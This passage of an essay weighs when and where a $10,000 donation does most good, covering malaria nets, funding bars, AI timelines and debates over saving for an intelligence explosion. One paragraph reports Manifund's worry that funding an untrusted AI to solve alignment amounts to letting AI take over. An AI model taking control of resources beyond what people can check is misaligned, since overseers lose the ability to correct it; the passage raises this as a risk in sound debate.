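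The second reason is AI progress. Coefficient Giving thinks that transformative AI, if it goes safely, could make the world so much richer that global health needs less charity. That would favor spending a fixed global health budget sooner. The two leaders who explain the decision, Alexander Berger and Otis Reid, have different AI timelines and describe the implications for this part of their work as nuanced. The third reason is that Good Ventures has long wanted to spend faster, and Coefficient Giving now defers more to that preference.

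AI may well matter to the first reason for the $1 billion too, because the expected money depends on what Coefficient Giving calls "extremely volatile assets", and shares in AI companies are the obvious candidates. But that reason would still apply if AI made donors rich and never affected malaria, and the $1 billion is not a bet that AI will soon end the disease.

The money may not come. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the future funding as the product of three uncertain quantities: what the assets will be worth, what share of them will go to charity soon, and what share of that will go to global health and related causes. If each is half what the funder expects, the total will be an eighth of what it expects. Coefficient Giving thinks the total is as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero, and prefers to act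 now and correct course later. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that AI wealth should make donors feel more urgency than earlier fortunes did, but also that few technology executives have managed to give most of their money away.

### What a lower bar means for the next dollar

As part of the same change, Coefficient Giving lowered its funding bar for global health and wellbeing from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At 1,000x, each dollar has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A health programme now has to save a year of healthy life for every $100 spent, compared with every $50 under the old bar.

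GiveWell uses different units from Coefficient Giving, which estimates that its own new bar is roughly 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell lowered its bar this year from 8 times the benchmark to 6. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (GiveWell, 2026) estimates that this may allow around $90 million in grants that GiveWell would otherwise have turned down.

An extra donation may pay for a grant close to the bar, so the table scales the Congo grant's results down to each bar. This assumes that weaker grants save lives and raise incomes in the same proportions as the Congo grant does.

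| Multiple of GiveWell's benchmark | Cost per death prevented | Deaths prevented by $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (the Congo grant) | $4,100 | 2.4 |
| 8 (GiveWell's old bar) | $8,200 | 1.2 |
| 6 (GiveWell's new bar) | $10,900 | 0.9 |
| 4.5 (Coefficient Giving's new bar) | $14,600 | 0.7 |

So the drop in GiveWell's bar reduced the effect of the donor's next dollar by about a quarter, and it would lose another quarter if GiveWell's bar fell to Coefficient Giving's. Restricting the gift to nets for the Congo doesn't avoid this, because a large funder that expects the gift can move its own money to the next grant on the list. Most of GiveWell's grants are still well above the bar. Coefficient Giving thinks it is rational for some donors to look elsewhere, but a mistake to exaggerate the importance of the change. GiveWell says needs still far exceed what it expects to raise, and promises to tell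 donors if it ever has so much money that they have better options elsewhere.

A falling bar is a reason to give sooner. If the bar drops by another quarter next year, money saved for a year has to grow by 33% to do as much good as it would now. If there is also a 15% annual chance of obsolescence, it has to grow by 57%.

Saving could do more good than giving now if the expected money fails to appear. AI would have disappointed investors, malaria would probably still be common, and charities that expanded during the surge would lose funding. A donor whose savings weren't in AI shares could fill part of the gap. But the expected gain is small. If GiveWell's bar went back up to 8, each dollar would do a third more good than today, so a one-in-four chance of that raises the expected good by about 8%. Even a 5% annual chance of obsolescence would reduce it by slightly more than that over two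 years.

### Waiting for the dust to settle

Uncertainty about AI is one argument for giving nothing yet. Nobody knows which problems, prices, laws and institutions will survive the next few years, so donors might do better to let their money grow and make new plans once AI's effects are clearer.

Waiting helps only if the donor learns something that changes the gift. Suppose $10,000 given to an AI safety organisation is equally likely to save ten lives or half a life in expectation. The average is 5.25, so a donor who has to choose today would prefer it to nets, which save 2.4 lives for the same money. A donor who could find out the truth within a year would fund the organisation if it was good and buy nets if it wasn't, saving 6.2 lives on average. But if there is a 15% chance that the delayed gift comes too late, that average falls to 5.3, and waiting gains almost nothing. Waiting would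 be worthwhile if that chance were 5%, but much worse than giving now if it were 40%.

This example makes waiting look better than it is because it assumes that a year is enough to learn whether the organisation works. AI safety work rarely gives such clear feedback. Donors have less to learn about nets or hen welfare, since nets will still stop mosquitoes and hens will still suffer in cages whatever happens to the technology industry. If a donor has no idea whether AI will make a programme more or less useful, the two possibilities roughly cancel out and the original plan is still the best guess.

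There may also never be a clear point at which the uncertainty ends. The AI Futures Project sharply revised its forecasts within three months, and a donor who waits for such revisions to stop could wait until the money no longer matters. One person's pause does little harm to a charity, but if a whole field followed the advice to wait, it would lose the expertise it needs for the new plans.

### MacAskill's case for saving

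William MacAskill has a more ambitious argument for waiting, which doesn't depend on the donor being confused. He discusses early-stage research with his colleague Tom Davidson in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 podcast from Forethought, the research organisation where he works. MacAskill thinks large donors should do most of their spending during an intelligence explosion, not before it. An intelligence explosion is a period when AI speeds up AI research so much that its abilities improve extremely fast.

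He expects investments to return perhaps 10 to 100 times their value for someone who takes transformative AI seriously, and thinks the market hasn't priced this in. Money could also buy more later. A charity today has to find, hire and manage people, which limits how quickly it can grow. If AI could fully replace human workers, a donor could pay for thousands of AI researchers to work on defences against biological weapons, improve computer security or study how AI models work inside. Prices would shift as intellectual labour became abundant, and donors who adapted faster than large institutions might find extraordinary bargains.

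If the returns were real, they would outweigh the obsolescence discount. Even with a 40% chance each year of becoming useless, money has a 22% chance of still being useful after three years, so a tenfold gain would make saving worth 2.2 times as much as giving now. The top of MacAskill's range is harder to believe for companies that are already huge. A hundredfold gain from Anthropic's opening valuation of $1.5 trillion would make it worth $150 trillion, well above the world's current annual output.

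In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, an August 2026 reply, the charity-funding platform Manifund reports that an unpublished draft by MacAskill suggests a large donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the donor should give 30% to 50%.

Its first objection is that other donors' wealth will grow just as fast. Many people who plan to give on a large scale already hold shares in AI companies that they can't yet sell. In Manifund's example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year would supply half of all funding. If the donor waits until the money grows to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that others are preparing to give will have grown to $1 trillion a year, and the donor will supply about 1%.

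This example exaggerates the loss. A billion dollars is about half of what funders give to AI safety this year, but $100 billion a year is plausible only as the total that AI wealth might provide for all causes. If a tenth of the later trillion went to AI safety, the donor would supply about 9% of the field's funding. That is still far below half, so giving now does over five times as much good if impact is proportional to a donor's share.

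But impact may not be proportional to share of total spending. If the total good done grows with the square root of total spending, so that quadrupling the money doubles the good, then adding $10 billion to $100 billion does about 18% more good than adding $1 billion to $1 billion. Saving would then be slightly better, before allowing for the chance that the money comes too late. The disagreement depends largely on how quickly extra money becomes less useful. MacAskill's claim about hiring AI workers is a reason to think it would stay useful for longer, though nobody has evidence from a comparable period.

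Manifund's second objection is about control. MacAskill suggests that a foundation could hand its operations to an aligned AI. Manifund replies that waiting until AI is even stronger, then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, sounds like letting AI take over, and that people should spend while they still have power. This seems the stronger of the two objections for work meant to prevent a takeover, because the money is most useful before anyone knows whether the AI that would spend it can be trusted.

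MacAskill doesn't want donors to stop giving altogether, but he thinks the best use of money now is often to prepare to give much more, and much faster, later. Manifund agrees, but argues that ordinary grants already do this. A new organisation needs time to work out what to do and earn outsiders' trust, and funders need time to see which grants worked. Some of that time may be impossible to shorten. MacAskill shares this worry and says his whole argument might fail if spending money well requires a slow series of real-world lessons that AI labour can't speed up.

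Savers may also change their minds, a problem known as value drift. Someone who plans to give in 2029 may by then have a bigger house, different friends or different politics. If each year of saving carries a 10% chance that the money never reaches charity, the chance of losing it within three years is about 27%. MacAskill suggests that large donors hand their money irrevocably to independent foundations bound by a constitution. A small donor can use a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charity, though the donor can still change their mind about which charity.

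MacAskill considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. Someone with $10 billion would soon run out of excellent projects trying to spend it all this year, and so has little to lose by keeping some back, while a donor with $10,000 needs to find only one good project. The small donor also couldn't hire thousands of AI researchers in 2029, even after a tenfold gain. A commenter on Manifund's reply doubted the gain itself, arguing that if outsize returns were that easy to earn, everyone able to earn them would be starting a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street.

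### How fast to spend on AI safety

Michael Dickens built a model to test the intuition that short timelines call for faster spending on AI safety. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, he assumes that all AI safety donors act together and share one pot of money. Someone develops AGI at an unknown date. The AGI is friendly if donors have paid for enough safety research by then, but nobody knows how much is enough, and if they fall short, everyone dies.

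The donors decide once a decade how much to spend on research, and the rest earns a return. Both the date of AGI and the amount of research needed follow log-normal distributions, which allow for a real chance that the best guess is wrong by a factor of ten. The donors get a benefit equal to the logarithm of their remaining money if the AGI is friendly, and nothing if everyone dies. Spending more raises the chance of survival but leaves less to enjoy afterwards, and the best schedule is the one with the highest expected benefit.

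| Median date of AGI | Best rate of spending |
|---|---|
| Within one decade | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1% to 2% |
| Around 2050, the middle of the surveys Dickens used | A peak of 3% a year |
| A century away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Shorter timelines justify faster spending, but even the shortest justify only 5% a year. That low rate depends heavily on how much the leftover money is worth. An earlier version of the model assumed that money had no value after AGI and that donors tried only to keep humanity alive. Donors then did best by spending a much larger share each decade, and under some conditions by spending everything at once. Dickens thought that version made the question trivial, since people who can buy only one thing should obviously buy a lot of it.

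His replacement also has a problem, because a logarithm has no natural zero. The comparison between extinction and having less money therefore depends on the unit of money the model uses. If the donors have 10 units, spending half lowers the logarithm from 2.3 to 1.6, a loss of 30%. If the same fortune is counted as 10 billion units, spending half lowers the logarithm by only 3%. In the first case, the donors should spend half only if it raises the chance of survival by at least 43% of its current value, and in the second only about 3%. For donors who care much more about whether humanity survives than about how rich their foundations are afterwards, 5% is too low.

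The model also can't represent the timelines that matter most in late 2026. Its donors decide only once a decade, so it treats AGI in two years and AGI in nine years almost the same. Dickens also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, which makes delay look less harmful than it is. He acknowledges that the model is a toy and wrong in many ways, and uses it mainly to check that the intuition doesn't rest on a mathematical mistake. When he wrote, he thought the best spending rate was more likely than not higher than donors' actual rate.

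Other models give higher rates. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably spend more now, in contrast to earlier work on "patient" philanthropy, which favoured investing because it assumed a low discount rate. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* uses a simpler method. For each possible date of the singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything, it divides the donor's money equally among the years before that date. It then averages the yearly amounts, weighted by the probability of each date. Suppose a donor has $10,000 and sees a 25% chance that the singularity comes in two years, a 50% chance in five and a 25% chance in twenty. The first year's gift is then 25% of $5,000, plus 50% of $2,000, plus 25% of $500, or about $2,400. This method leaves out investment returns and assumes equal yearly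 gifts without testing whether they are best.

The choice also depends on how much money can achieve on each timeline. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighting each timeline by its probability multiplied by the impact a strategy would be expected to have on it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years, and a dollar spent now would do three times as much good in that case as a dollar saved for later would do otherwise. The short timeline then gets a weight of 0.9 (0.3 × 3), against 0.7 for the longer ones. If the dollar spent now would do only twice as much good, the longer timelines get more weight, at 0.7 against 0.6.

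The best rate in Dickens's model is for everyone's money combined, so these schedules don't imply that one small donor should give 5% or 24% of their money each year. A $10,000 gift is too small to bring total spending to the right level, so the donor should give all of it now if the field as a whole is spending too slowly, and save all of it if the field is spending too fast. The same reasoning applies to dividing money between causes.

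### Whether to split $10,000

Coefficient Giving funds both malaria nets and AI safety, which may make splitting look like the sophisticated choice. Within its global health work, it supports GiveWell's recommendations alongside its own grants mainly because of diminishing returns. A large funder should keep moving money between grants until an extra dollar would do the same amount of good in each, because until then it could save more lives without spending more. That is why Coefficient Giving tries to align its funding bar with GiveWell's.

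A $10,000 donation won't use up the best opportunities. The last dollar buys nets at practically the same price as the first, so if one option is better for the first dollar, it is still better for the last. Very small projects are an exception. If a new group needs $4,000 to finish an investigation and has no good use for more, the donor should give it $4,000 and send the rest elsewhere.

Moral uncertainty gives a different reason to split. A donor may be unsure whether future generations count as much as people alive today, or whether a tiny chance of preventing extinction should come before helping a sick child. Multiplying each view's stakes by its probability usually sends all the money to the view with the largest stakes. To avoid this, some people prefer to divide the money among the views in proportion to their confidence in each. Coefficient Giving calls a related approach worldview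 diversification, and its leaders disagree about it. Berger sees modest extra value in GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants for this reason, while Reid thinks the ordinary comparison of returns already accounts for it.

Fairness to different moral views is a reason for a small donor to split only if they want their own giving to be fair to each view. Someone who wants the world's money to reflect several views can look at what others already fund and give everything to whichever view gets too little. The choice between bed nets and AI safety is also less of a moral dispute than it seems, because on most estimates from 2026, AI safety does more good even if only people alive today count. The donor mainly doubts whether those estimates are right, and doubt about facts is no reason to split for someone who wants to save the most lives on average.

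Other donors split because they want to be certain they have helped someone, but splitting gives less certainty than people expect. Halving the money for nets raises the chance of preventing no deaths from about 9% to 30%. But donors who are content to have protected people, even if none of them would have died, can be sure of doing so with a much smaller donation. For example, $3,000 buys a season of malaria medicine for more than 400 children.

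To see how many fewer lives a split might save, suppose Impact List's estimate that $10,000 of AI safety work saves 67 lives is equally likely to be ten or a hundred times too high. The nets column still uses 2.4 deaths prevented per $10,000.

| Nets | AI safety | Lives saved if the estimate is 10 times too high | If it is 100 times too high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
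| $5,000 | $5,000 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| $3,000 | $7,000 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| $0 | $10,000 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 3.7 |

Giving everything to AI safety saves the most lives on average. For a very cautious donor, who looks only at the worse column, giving everything to nets is best. A split is best for a donor who wants to limit how far they could fall short of the best choice in hindsight. Giving everything to nets could save up to 4.3 fewer lives than that choice, and giving everything to AI safety up to 1.7 fewer. Giving $3,000 to nets and $7,000 to AI safety reduces the largest possible shortfall to about 1.3 lives.

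That allocation is reasonable for a donor who wants to limit regret, or who puts about 30% weight on a moral view that favours nets. On average, it saves 0.4 fewer lives than giving everything to AI safety. Wanting to help someone for certain can also justify it, as long as the donor recognises that they are accepting this loss for their own sake. A donor without any of these reasons should choose one cause. The case for splitting is weaker still if the next dollar given to nets achieves only what the bar for nets implies, rather than the Congo average, because $3,000 then prevents only about 0.3 deaths.

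Wagner disliked having to choose between proven health charities and hard-to-judge AI research, and found an even split only a little less frustrating. He suggested looking for work that combines the two aims, such as reforming clinical trials so that AI-designed medicines reach people sooner, or getting those medicines to poor countries that can't afford them. One gift might then both help people soon and affect how the arrival of AI goes. Wagner wasn't sure that any such work would be as effective as the best health charities or the best AI research, and a donor should hold it to the same standard.

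A donor who decides in December 2026 to give $3,000 to malaria work and $7,000 to AI safety can give the malaria money at once, preferably for medicine in the next season, since nets may not be hung until 2028. The AI safety money can wait a few weeks while the donor questions the people running two or three small projects. Setting a deadline helps, such as the end of March, along with naming a specialist fund that will get the $7,000 if no project has persuaded the donor by then.
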